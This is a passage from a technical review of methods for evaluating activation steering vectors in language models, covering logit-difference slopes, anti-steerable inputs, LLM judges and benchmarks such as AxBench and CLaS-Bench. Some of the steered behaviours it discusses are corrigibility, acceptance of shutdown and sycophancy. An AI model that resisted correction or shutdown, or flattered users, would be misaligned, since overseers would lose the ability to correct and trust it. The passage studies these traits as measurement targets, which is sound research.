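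(The last row seems to count acceptance of being shut down, despite its name. The instruction meant to encourage this behaviour tells the model that it does not care about survival.)

All seven vectors work in the sense that every probability is higher at +1 than at −1. But adding the sycophancy vector made the sycophantic answer less likely than with no steering, and adding the myopia vector had no effect. For both, the difference between +1 and −1 comes entirely from subtracting the vector. In the 13B model, the myopia vector worked in both directions, but adding the sycophancy vector still didn't make the sycophantic answer more likely.

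Panickssery and colleagues also compared the vector with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. In the 13B model, the vector alone scored higher than the prompt alone on four of the seven behaviours. For corrigibility, the probability of the corrigible answer was 0.79 with the prompt, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. The vector had much less effect when the system prompt told the model never to let users change it, raising the probability only from 0.53 to 0.59.

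### The logit difference and the steerability slope

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of the datasets come from a collection of questions that a language model wrote, with about 1,000 questions for each trait. These questions cover political and religious views, personality traits, and attitudes to power and shutdown. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and 50% to test the vector.

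They replaced the probability with the logit difference,

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer).

If only the two answers count, the matching answer has probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is its log-probability minus that of the other answer. Ranking by m or by this probability gives the same order, but a given change in m moves the probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Raising m by 1.5 takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.82 if m starts at 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.99 if m starts at 3. A vector can therefore look weak when its effect is measured in probability just because the model already favoured the matching answer.

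Tan and colleagues measured m at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. The propensity curve plots the mean of m against strength, and they define steerability as the slope of the straight line that best fits this curve. The small example below uses three strengths and two inputs.

| Steering strength | −1 | 0 | 1 | Slope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First input | −3.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
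| Second input | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Mean | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

When the strengths are symmetric around zero, the least-squares slope is the sum of each strength times its m, divided by the sum of the squared strengths. For the means this is

((−1)(−1) + (0)(0.5) + (1)(2)) / (1 + 0 + 1) = 3/2 = 1.5.

The average looks like a vector that works, yet the vector pushes the second input the wrong way.

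The slope also discards the shape of the curve. A line fitted to the sycophancy row of the earlier table would slope upwards, at 0.04 per unit of strength, even though adding that vector lowered the probability. The slope doesn't show whether any answers changed, either. If m rises from −6 to −4.5 over one unit of strength, the slope is a sizeable 1.5, but the model still picks the other answer almost every time.

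### Anti-steerable inputs

Tan and colleagues examined the slope for each input separately. For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that their slopes were negative.

A share of anti-steerable inputs near half is also what one would expect from a vector with no consistent effect. If injection nudges each input slightly up or down at random, about half of the slopes will be negative. The share therefore doesn't distinguish a useless vector from one that strongly helps some inputs and harms others. The distribution of the slopes is more informative. In some datasets, such as the one on myopic reward, Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of slopes, and in some cases one of them was below zero. A separate cluster below zero looks more like a real reversal on one kind of input than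 like noise.

The position of the matching answer partly explained why some inputs were easier to steer than others. Inputs were easier to steer when the matching answer was B in one corrigibility dataset, and when it was A in a dataset about whether the model knows it is a language model. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" generally worked better. These differences appeared even though each letter and word matched the behaviour equally often in the training questions.

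This bias in steerability differs from language models' tendency to prefer a particular option, such as A. A fixed preference for A adds the same amount to m at every strength, which moves the curve up or down without changing its slope. Correcting for the preference would therefore not remove the bias in steerability. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), which proposes another steering method, randomises the order of the answers and averages its results over three assignments. This makes the average fairer but doesn't help a user whose question has an unfavourable layout. The letters and words accounted for much of the variation in slope in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

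Braun found a similar rate in Llama 2 7B Chat, where about a third of the inputs across 36 of these datasets were anti-steerable, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Braun uses a slightly different definition, counting an input as anti-steerable if m is lower at a strength of 1 than without steering. An input whose curve rises and then falls, like the sycophancy row, is anti-steerable by this definition but can have a positive slope.

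*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses the same word in a third way, for prompts that barely respond at ordinary strengths, which were about a quarter of its prompts. A strength of 8 shifted the logit difference on almost all of them, but the completions often became incoherent or went off topic. This is a good reason not to keep increasing the strength until every input responds. Measuring only the logit difference would not reveal the problem.

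### Transfer to other prompts

A vector built from one kind of prompt has to work on others to be useful. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompts. For a dataset about whether the model believes humans are watching it, one instruction told the model it was being watched and another told it that it wasn't. They put the instruction in either the system prompt or the user's message, and in some tests the two contradicted each other.

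Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt were mostly easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. However, steerability fell on average, particularly for Qwen. Rank correlation does not capture this drop because it measures only whether the order stays the same. It would be 1 even if every slope fell by half.

Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the two prompts. The relationship was weak. The rank correlation between the gap in behaviour and the success of transfer was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The result is still inconvenient because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that a model does not already show.

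All of these tests kept the multiple-choice format. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) instead moved 36 vectors from the prompts used to extract them to two practical tasks, summarising text and writing emails. The target traits became significantly weaker in the output. A vector that still works under a new system prompt may therefore fail on a new kind of task.

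### What predicts a reliable vector

Some behaviours are much easier to steer than others, and this seems to depend mainly on the dataset. Datasets ranked similarly by steerability in Llama and Qwen, with a correlation of 0.769. To explain this, Braun examined the hidden states used to compute the vector and found two measures that predict reliability.

One measure is directional agreement. Each pair of training prompts gives a difference Δᵢ, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences. Agreement is the mean cosine similarity between each Δᵢ and v. Disagreement also shortens v, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71. The differences (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel completely. In Braun's data, cancellation left v about half as long as the typical difference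 for the most steerable datasets and less than a quarter as long for the least steerable.

The other measure is how well the hidden states for matching and non-matching answers separate along the line through their two averages. Braun uses the discriminability index,

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the line and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. Suppose the averages are 1 and −1. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and they hardly overlap. If it is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily, so a fixed shift will suit some inputs and not others.

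Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Both measures use only the training data, so a researcher can calculate them before injecting anything. Training an accurate classifier does not rule out poor steerability, because a behaviour can be easy to decode from hidden states but still hard to steer. Braun trained classifiers on the hidden states of a poorly steerable dataset and found other directions along which the two groups barely overlapped, although the separation was still smaller than in the highly steerable dataset.

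Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt, some with explicit instructions or five examples of the behaviour. For the same dataset, the vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. They performed about equally well on average, but still moved between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way. Datasets that were hard to steer with one prompt type were usually hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that the cause is how the model represents the behaviour, which a single direction sometimes cannot capture.

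However, Braun also found that the effects of the seven types of vector were much less correlated at the level of individual inputs, and for some pairs the correlation was negative. So the behaviour may determine how often steering fails, while the inputs on which it fails depend partly on the prompts used to build the vector.

The predictors may not help with individual inputs either. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.034) between the similarity of difference vectors and the result of steering a single sample. Braun's measures can help a researcher choose which behaviours to try steering, but they won't identify the inputs on which steering has the opposite effect.

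The evidence is also correlational and comes from one model. Agreement and steerability could both result from something else, such as the model having one clear direction for the behaviour. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) expect the findings to hold for other methods that add a constant vector, including function vectors, but are less sure about methods that transform the hidden state with a matrix. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) extends the idea by comparing the slope with several measures of separation for each combination of dataset and layer.

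### Scoring written continuations

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that a steering test should meet four requirements. It should use open-ended contexts like those in which people will use the vector. It should account for the model's probabilities as well as the words it happens to produce. Its scores should be comparable across behaviours, which rules out measures like counting wedding-related words. And it should compare the steered model with the unsteered one, particularly on inputs where the unsteered model does not already show the behaviour.

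Multiple-choice tests fail the first requirement, and ordinary grading of generated text fails the second. Pres and colleagues therefore propose an intermediate test. They take 50 open-ended questions and have GPT-4 write two continuations for each, one that matches the behaviour and one that opposes it. The steered and unsteered models process the same continuations without generating any text, and the score depends on the probability each model assigns to them.

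The calculation focuses on the hard cases, which are the matching continuations with the lowest probability under the unsteered model and the opposing ones with the highest. Pres and colleagues first rescale each model's log-likelihoods, then average the change over the hardest 25%, 50% and 75% of each group. The table gives the 25% and 75% results for Llama 2 7B Chat. Positive numbers are good in every column. Inference-time intervention is an older method that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. The other rows use contrastive activation addition at a strength of 2.

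| Intervention | Rise in matching text, hardest 25% | Fall in opposing text, hardest 25% | Rise in matching text, hardest 75% | Fall in opposing text, hardest 75% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Hallucination vector, subtracted | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Hallucination vector, added | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Corrigibility vector | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.003 |
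| Myopia vector | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy vector | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The truthfulness intervention worked as intended in all four columns. The myopia vector made both impatient and patient answers less likely, but it reduced the patient ones more. This would count as a success by logit difference, which measures only the gap between two answers. The most useful feature of the method is that it measures the two changes separately, which shows that the vector did not make the impatient text more likely. The corrigibility vector, which raised the multiple-choice probability from 0.64 to 0.91 at half this strength, had almost no effect on the matching text here.

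Pres and colleagues conclude that contrastive activation addition works less well than earlier reports suggested. The numbers give some support to this conclusion, but they are small and have no error bars, and the hardest 25% of 50 continuations is only about a dozen texts. The sycophancy row measures whether the vector changes the model's preference between true and invented statements, so a score near zero does not mean that the vector fails to produce sycophancy.

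The test does not fully meet its own first requirement either, because GPT-4 wrote the continuations and Llama might never write anything like them. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it matters less because they compare the same text with and without steering. The test may also understate real effects. Most words in a sentence about accepting correction would also appear in a sentence refusing it, so a real shift in probability at one or two decisive words may barely change the total.

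### Do fixed answers test the wrong thing?

The most cited example of a mismatch between multiple-choice and open-ended answers also comes from Pres and colleagues. They added the corrigibility vector to Llama 2 7B Chat and asked it to authorize a change to a more formal tone. Given options A and B, the model chose "Yes, I authorize this change". When the options were removed, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

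The example is weaker evidence than it appears. It consists of one question with one sampled answer to each version, and Pres and colleagues explain in an appendix that a system prompt told the model never to let users change it. Panickssery and colleagues put the same question to the same model, steering at the same layer and strength, and report a free-form answer that authorises the change. They do not mention an opposing system prompt for that example. In their 13B results, the vector had only a small effect on multiple-choice questions when such a prompt was present. The system prompt may therefore have contributed as much to the failure as the format did, even though both versions included it.

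Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate free answers from 0 to 10 for each behaviour. Averaged over many questions, these ratings sometimes disagreed with the multiple-choice probabilities. In the 7B model, the probability of the refusing option was 0.42 with the refusal vector subtracted and 0.89 with it added, but the ratings of free answers were 4.60 and 4.62. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice probability but raised the free-answer rating from 0.58 to 1.26. Corrigibility increased in both formats. Someone who relied on the multiple-choice scores would have kept a refusal vector that had almost no effect on refusal in free answers and might have discarded a sycophancy vector that worked.

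*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports similarly mixed results in newer models. Its sycophancy vectors shifted free-text answers in the intended directions, with average scores of 1.35 when subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when added. For refusal, subtraction lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but addition also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. For hallucination, addition and subtraction both raised the score by about the same amount. Some steered answers in Llama 3.1 also failed to end within 4,096 tokens, a fault that tests using one-letter answers cannot detect.

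The most probable first letter may not match the answer the model writes, even on a multiple-choice question. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities often misrepresent what instruction-tuned models go on to write, especially on sensitive topics where they may refuse. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Llama 2 7B Chat scored 34.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when the researchers used the first token, and 43.1% when they read the written answer. For one Mistral model, the two scores were almost identical.

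This objection applies less to the steering tests. Tan and colleagues checked that A and B were consistently the two highest-scoring tokens, and Braun's test prompts end with "Answer: (", which leaves the model little choice but to give a letter. Tan and colleagues also cite the earlier finding that the text after the letter usually agrees with it. The probabilities therefore fairly measure which letter the model would choose. However, the situation is artificial, because the model has to answer before it can explain, qualify or refuse.

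Fixed answers still have advantages over free text. Reading two logits takes one forward pass and no judge, so Tan and colleagues could test 40 datasets at seven strengths and examine every input separately. *Don't Lose Focus* includes a multiple-choice test partly to show that its results do not depend on grading by a language model, which may be biased. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) calls the format a convenient testbed but unrepresentative of real use. Free text has no single token to score and no obvious token from which to take the vector.

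Probabilities can also reveal a shift that doesn't show in the generated text. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards myopia and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. A system prompt told it to be farsighted, and it wrote that it would prefer the "latter option". But just before the word "latter", the steered model gave "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 0.39 each. Together with "shorter", "short" and a few rarer words, the impatient continuations had a probability of about 0.55. None of the unsteered model's ten most likely words was impatient. Another random draw could easily have produced the opposite answer, and a grader who read only this one would have missed the effect.

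Tests that measure the probability of fixed answers work well for comparing layers, studying variation between inputs and detecting small effects. They are poor evidence that a vector will control the text a model generates, because they too often overstate or understate the vector's effect on that text.

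## Grading the text that a steered model writes

A vector that succeeds on multiple-choice questions often has a different effect on free text, so the most direct test is to grade text that the steered model writes. The grade must cover whether the text shows the intended behaviour, answers the request and makes sense. Early studies used word counts and small classifiers, and many recent ones use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's text.

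### Word counts, perplexity and token insertion

In the layer sweep described earlier, Turner and colleagues counted a completion as steered if it contained a wedding-related word. This check takes almost no compute and requires no judgment, but it doesn't distinguish good text from bad. One of the failures they list used a wedding vector multiplied by 100. The output was mostly broken sentences, but it would have passed because it contained "This is the wedding that I'm not even thinking about anymore". The check might also miss a sensible paragraph about vows and a cake if none of its words counted as wedding-related.

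They also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts existing text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Turner and colleagues sampled 300,000 web documents, half of them containing a wedding-related word, and split them into sentences. They computed GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with the wedding vector injected at layer 16, and separately with the word "weddings" placed before the sentence. The table shows each result divided by the perplexity of the unmodified model, so numbers below 1 are improvements.

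| Sentences | Vector injected | Word placed before the text |
|---|---:|---:|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| About other things | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Adding the vector and adding the word to the prompt helped about equally on wedding text, but the extra word made the model noticeably worse on everything else. Turner and colleagues conclude that the vector works at least partly by a different mechanism from prompting. But the comparison is a little unfair to prompting, because people wouldn't normally steer a model by putting one word in front of an unrelated sentence.

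The experimenters tested the same idea more directly with a vector computed from "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20. Adding it at layer 20 with a strength of 10 made GPT-2-XL insult the reader. If the vector worked like an extra word in the prompt, the difference between the two words' embeddings should have the same effect, because a model receives a word only as its embedding. When they added that difference at layer 20, they saw little or no extra anger. A vector taken just before layer 2 and added at layer 20 did make the completions angrier, though some still called the reader "a very nice person".

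This suggests that the first layers turn the words into something more effective for steering. However, hidden states have much smaller norms at early layers than at layer 20, with a large jump between layers 0 and 2, so the embedding difference was also a smaller vector. Rescaling all three vectors to the same norm would have separated the effects of direction and size. The results also rest on a few samples judged by eye.

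For topics other than weddings, Turner and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether each completion was about the target topic, an early use of an LLM judge. For sentiment, they had OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, continue positive film reviews in a negative tone, and they graded the results with a trained classifier. The classifier labeled 17.5% of continuations negative without steering and 43.2% with it. Disfluency, measured using perplexity, rose from 9.0 to 24.2, and similarity to the original review fell from 0.430 to 0.387. Reporting the three numbers separately discloses these losses, but it leaves open whether the steered model is better overall.

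### Scoring concept, instruction and fluency together

Wu and colleagues built *AxBench* to compare many methods on long answers, using one score that combines success and quality. It covers two layers in each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a list of automatically generated labels for sparse autoencoder features, and ran one steering task and one detection task.

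Each concept has 144 training examples. For the positive half, GPT-4o-mini answered ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. The negative half consists of normal answers to instructions from the Gemma model that would later be steered. The data for one concept cost less than a cent. Because different models wrote the two halves, a difference of means will pick up some of the contrast between GPT-4o-mini's writing and Gemma's along with the concept.

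To test steering, Wu and colleagues drew 10 instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of general user requests. The steered model wrote up to 128 tokens in response to each, at 14 different steering factors. An LLM judge then gave every answer a 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: how well it incorporated the concept (c), how well it related to the instruction (i), and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

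S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Scores of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. An answer that ignores the question to talk about the bridge therefore earns no more than an ordinary answer that never mentions it. This is a sensible choice, because larger factors lowered the instruction score for every steering method, and an ordinary average would have rewarded methods for pushing too hard.

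An answer without a zero has an S between 1 and 2. If S averages 0.24 over many answers, then between 12% and 24% of the answers have no zero.

For each concept and method, Wu and colleagues chose the factor that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. Prompting and fine-tuning have no factor to choose. For prompting, a language model wrote one prompt for each concept, and Wu and colleagues placed it before the instruction.

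The detection task measures how well each method distinguishes texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows each task's scores averaged over the four layers.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
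| LoReFT (fine-tuning of hidden states) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning, smaller model only | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen on training data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

The full fine-tuning figure is less certain than the others, since it covers only the first 20 concepts.

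Wu and colleagues introduce ReFT-r1, a method that learns one vector w for both detecting a concept and steering toward it. The detection score at token i is aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ·w). During training, the method adds w to every hidden state, multiplied by the average of the k highest detection scores in the text. Training adjusts w to make answers that contain the concept more likely, with a penalty on detection scores outside the top k. The resulting vector scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, the usual choice of steering vector.

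Prompting outperformed the steering vectors, and its lead grew with the size of the model. At the earlier layer of Gemma-2-2B, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting scored 0.698. At the earlier layer of Gemma-2-9B, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and prompting scored 1.075. The larger model was presumably better at following written instructions, but this didn't improve steering with vectors.

The lead of difference of means over sparse autoencoders is less impressive than it looks from the averages. Difference of means won 58.7% of the concept-by-concept comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Both averages are so low that many of those ties may have been at zero.

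The methods rank very differently on detection, so good detection is a poor reason to choose a vector for injection. Difference of means, the probe and ReFT-r1 were best at detection, with no statistically significant difference between them, but the probe was near the bottom for steering. Choosing the sparse autoencoder feature using the training data instead of the feature's label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

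The detection scores need some caution because a method can do well on most of the test from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues made the test harder by including texts that use a word related to the concept in another sense, but a classifier that only counts words still reached 0.914. The order of the methods barely changed when they made the test more realistic by adding 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept.

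### Better vectors from the same data

Later results change parts of this ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen came close to the benchmark's LoRA score with sparse autoencoder features that they chose and labelled under supervision. This fits an explanation that Wu and colleagues had offered. The automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas, so a feature may have steered towards something slightly different from its label.

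The low score for difference of means could have a similar cause. The benchmark averages hidden states over every token of texts in which the concept already appears, and this kind of source gave weak vectors in the comparison by Ye and colleagues described earlier. Their success rates are not on the same scale as the benchmark's scores, so it is unclear how much a better source would improve the method's ranking. But 0.239 isn't necessarily the best score the method can achieve.

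### Steering the output language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) applies a similar test to a behaviour that is easier to verify, answering in a chosen language. It has the same 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, machine-translated from English and corrected by native speakers. For each target language, the model receives all 2,240 questions and should answer them in that language. A small classifier, fastText, identifies the language of each answer. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, gives each answer a single rating from 0 to 2 for relevance and coherence, and is told to ignore the answer's language. The final score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the average judge rating, expressed here out of 100.

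The prompting baselines add an instruction such as "Respond in German" to the question, with the instruction written in either English or the target language. Each vector is the difference between the average hidden states for two languages, computed from 10 million tokens per language.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 88.9 |
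| Difference of means | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Changing language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| Difference of means in a sparse autoencoder | 42.3 | not tested |

On Llama, the vector scored higher than both instructions in 26 of the 32 languages. The exceptions were Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Slovak and Swahili, and some gaps were large. In Maltese, the vector scored 15.6 and the English instruction scored 68.7. On Aya, a model built for multilingual use, both instructions scored higher than the vector on average.

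Much of the disagreement comes from how badly Llama followed the instruction. When the target was English, only 3.7% of its answers were in English. One question in 32 is in English, so a model that always replied in the language of the question would reach 3.1%. Given the same instruction, Aya answered in English 89.1% of the time. The instruction was a short sentence at the end of the question, which is a weaker baseline than the purpose-written prompts in *AxBench*, and a better prompt might have closed much of the gap on Llama.

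The two benchmarks also average in a different order. *CLaS-Bench* averages the relevance and language scores separately and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, while Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean for each answer first. Suppose half of a model's answers are gibberish in the right language, and the other half are excellent answers in the wrong one. None of the answers is useful, but the first method gives a score of 50%, while the second gives zero. For the same reason, the overall scores in *CLaS-Bench* are higher than the plain averages of the 32 language scores, which for Llama are about 82 for the vector and 64 for the English instruction. The vector still wins by a wide margin, but a score of 84.5 does not mean that 84.5% of answers were both relevant and in the right language.

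### Steering summaries

Summaries are a useful test because the source document limits what a good answer can contain. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of messenger chats, news articles and scientific papers towards or away from a topic, positive sentiment, simple language or toxicity. They computed each difference-of-means vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts and injected it at middle-to-late layers of 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They tested 11 steering strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 documents per setting.

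Braun and colleagues scored the target properties with classifiers and similar automatic measures. They measured quality by perplexity, the share of word pairs that were not repeats, and each summary's similarity to a human-written reference. The scores are averages for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, on the news articles.

| Property | Strength −2 | Strength −1 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt in favour | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
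|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Target topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Steering with a strength of 1 affected sentiment and topic about as much as a prompt did, and a strength of 2 affected them much more. Prompting improved more than steering as model size increased, and the two methods were about equally effective in larger models.

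Most of the apparent conflict with the earlier ranking disappears once quality is taken into account. Prompting barely changed the quality of the summaries. Steering also had little effect at low strengths, but beyond a strength of 2 in either direction it substantially reduced quality in every model. The models first invented facts that suited the requested tone, such as good news that was not in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. A score that combined control with quality, like the harmonic mean above, would penalise both failures. The kind of target also matters, because sentiment can colour a whole summary, whereas an answer about time management has no natural place for the Golden Gate Bridge.

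Using a prompt and a vector together gave the best results. In Gemma 12B, the combination moved average sentiment to about ±0.5 at a strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5. At the same strength, the combination could do more damage than the vector alone, so its benefit comes from needing less strength. Braun and colleagues also tried skipping the injection at tokens where the hidden state was already further towards the target than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the effect.

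### How far to trust an LLM judge

Researchers use LLM judges mainly because there are so many outputs to grade. The benchmark by Wu and colleagues uses 500 concepts, 10 instructions and 14 steering factors, which produces 70,000 answers for every steering method at every layer, and each answer needs three ratings. Few research groups could pay people to rate that many answers, so people usually rate only a small sample as a check.

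Gao and colleagues checked their judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, against a human annotator. The judge read the question, the target concept and the steered answer, then labelled the answer as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted. The annotator labelled 102 of the outputs using the same definitions, and the judge agreed on 94%.

The judge's agreement with the annotator is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 88% to 97%. Half of the outputs were corrupted text, which is usually easy to recognise. The judge was least reliable when it called an answer normal, and the annotator disagreed with 16% of those labels. Because only one person annotated the outputs, we also can't tell how often two people would have disagreed. The result supports using the judge for these three coarse labels, but it is weaker evidence for finer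 judgements, such as whether an answer deserves a 1 or a 2.

The effect of judge errors depends on whether they are the same for every method. Suppose a judge recognises a share s of the real successes and wrongly passes a share f of the failures. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is

sp + f(1 − p).

If s and f are the same for two methods, the measured difference between the methods is the true difference multiplied by s − f, and their order stays the same. With s = 0.92 and f = 0.02, a true difference of 20 points is measured as 18. The order can change only if s or f differs between the methods, for example because the judge gives credit whenever an answer names the concept and one method produces such answers more often.

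Scoring the same outputs with a second judge model is a simple way to check for bias in the first. Ye and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as their main judge and found high agreement with independent labels on a sample. They then rescored everything with Gemma-3-27B, and the main pattern held. This result makes it less likely that the findings depend on one judge's biases, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both models share.

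The judge's instructions determine what counts as success. Suppose a user asks for a good evening habit, and a model steered toward dogs writes a fluent paragraph about dogs that never mentions habits. Under the three labels of Gao and colleagues, this is a success, because the text is coherent and relates to the concept. It would probably also pass under Ye and colleagues' criteria, which are whether the text expresses the target and is normal and readable. In *AxBench* it would score zero for following the instruction, and therefore zero overall. Success rates measured under different judge instructions therefore can't be compared, even for the same concept and model.

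A judge also has to understand the text. When Aya received an English instruction to answer in Georgian, Kazakh or Swahili, the judge in *CLaS-Bench*, Qwen3-8B, gave it average relevance scores of 37, 48 and 48 out of 100, compared with more than 95 for most languages. The low scores may come from Aya's poor writing in these languages or from Qwen3-8B's poor comprehension of them. Native speakers corrected the questions, but they would need to rate the answers too to show which explanation is right.

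### Rules and classifiers in place of a judge

Some behaviours are simple enough to measure without an opinion. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, steered four models towards other languages and towards shorter answers, using the questions from *CLaS-Bench*. They counted an answer as being in the target language only if fastText gave that language a probability above 95%. For conciseness they compared token counts:

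score = 1 − min(steered length / unsteered length, 1).

A 60-token answer in place of a 300-token one scores 0.8. Repeating the calculation on the same texts will give the same result, whereas a judge may score them differently the second time.

Such rules are limited because each measures only one thing. An empty answer would get a perfect score for conciseness, so Kang and colleagues still need a judge for relevance. One answer they present as a success, from a model steered towards both German and brevity, contains "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit". It is short and clearly German, but both articles have the wrong ending, an error that a language classifier isn't designed to detect.

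Strong steering also makes classifiers less reliable, because it produces text unlike anything they were trained on. In the summarisation study, the scores from two readability models conflicted for Llama 3B once the steering strength exceeded 2, because the text had become incoherent. Toxicity scores rose at about the same strengths, but the output was often a loop of toxic words, which would look like successful steering on a graph of the toxicity score alone. Using two or more classifiers helps, since a sudden disagreement between them is a good sign that they are no longer measuring what they were built to measure.

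Perplexity alone is not enough to measure fluency, because repetitive text is easy to predict and can look fluent by this measure. In the tests on Llama 8B, the share of non-repeated word pairs was the most sensitive indicator of damage at moderate steering strengths. For most purposes, a reasonable design uses rules for anything with an exact definition, a judge for the rest, and people to grade a sample that includes text from the highest strengths.

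### Choosing the layer and strength on separate data

Even with a perfect grader, results will be inflated if the researcher tries many settings and reports only the best. Suppose a vector's true success rate is 30% at each of 14 strengths, and each strength is tested on five instructions. If the results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one strength will succeed on three or more of the five by luck. On average, the best of the 14 will score about 66%, more than twice the true rate.

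Testing the chosen strength on new instructions removes this bias, and the expected score falls back to 30%. This is why Wu and colleagues divide their ten instructions. In practice, neighbouring strengths tend to succeed on the same instructions, so the inflation is smaller than in the example. It also shrinks as the test set grows. With 1,000 instructions per strength, the highest score among 14 equally good strengths would average about 32%.

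*CLaS-Bench* reports each method at the best layer and strength from its own sweep and doesn't describe using separate questions to choose them. This gave the vectors an advantage over the prompts, which had nothing to tune. But with 2,240 answers per target language, chance can't explain a 17-point lead. Uneven tuning is a bigger concern. In the sweep, the sparse autoencoder worked best at a strength of 15, but the list of final settings gives 5. If the list is right, the score of 42.3 understates how well that method works.

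Ye and colleagues searched over even more settings, varying the layer that supplied the vector, the layer that received it and the steering strength. To check the main comparison, they split the questions into validation and test sets in five random ways and chose all three settings on the validation questions. Vectors read from the end of the prompt still beat those averaged over finished answers, so the search did not create the difference between the two sources, though it may have inflated the success rates.

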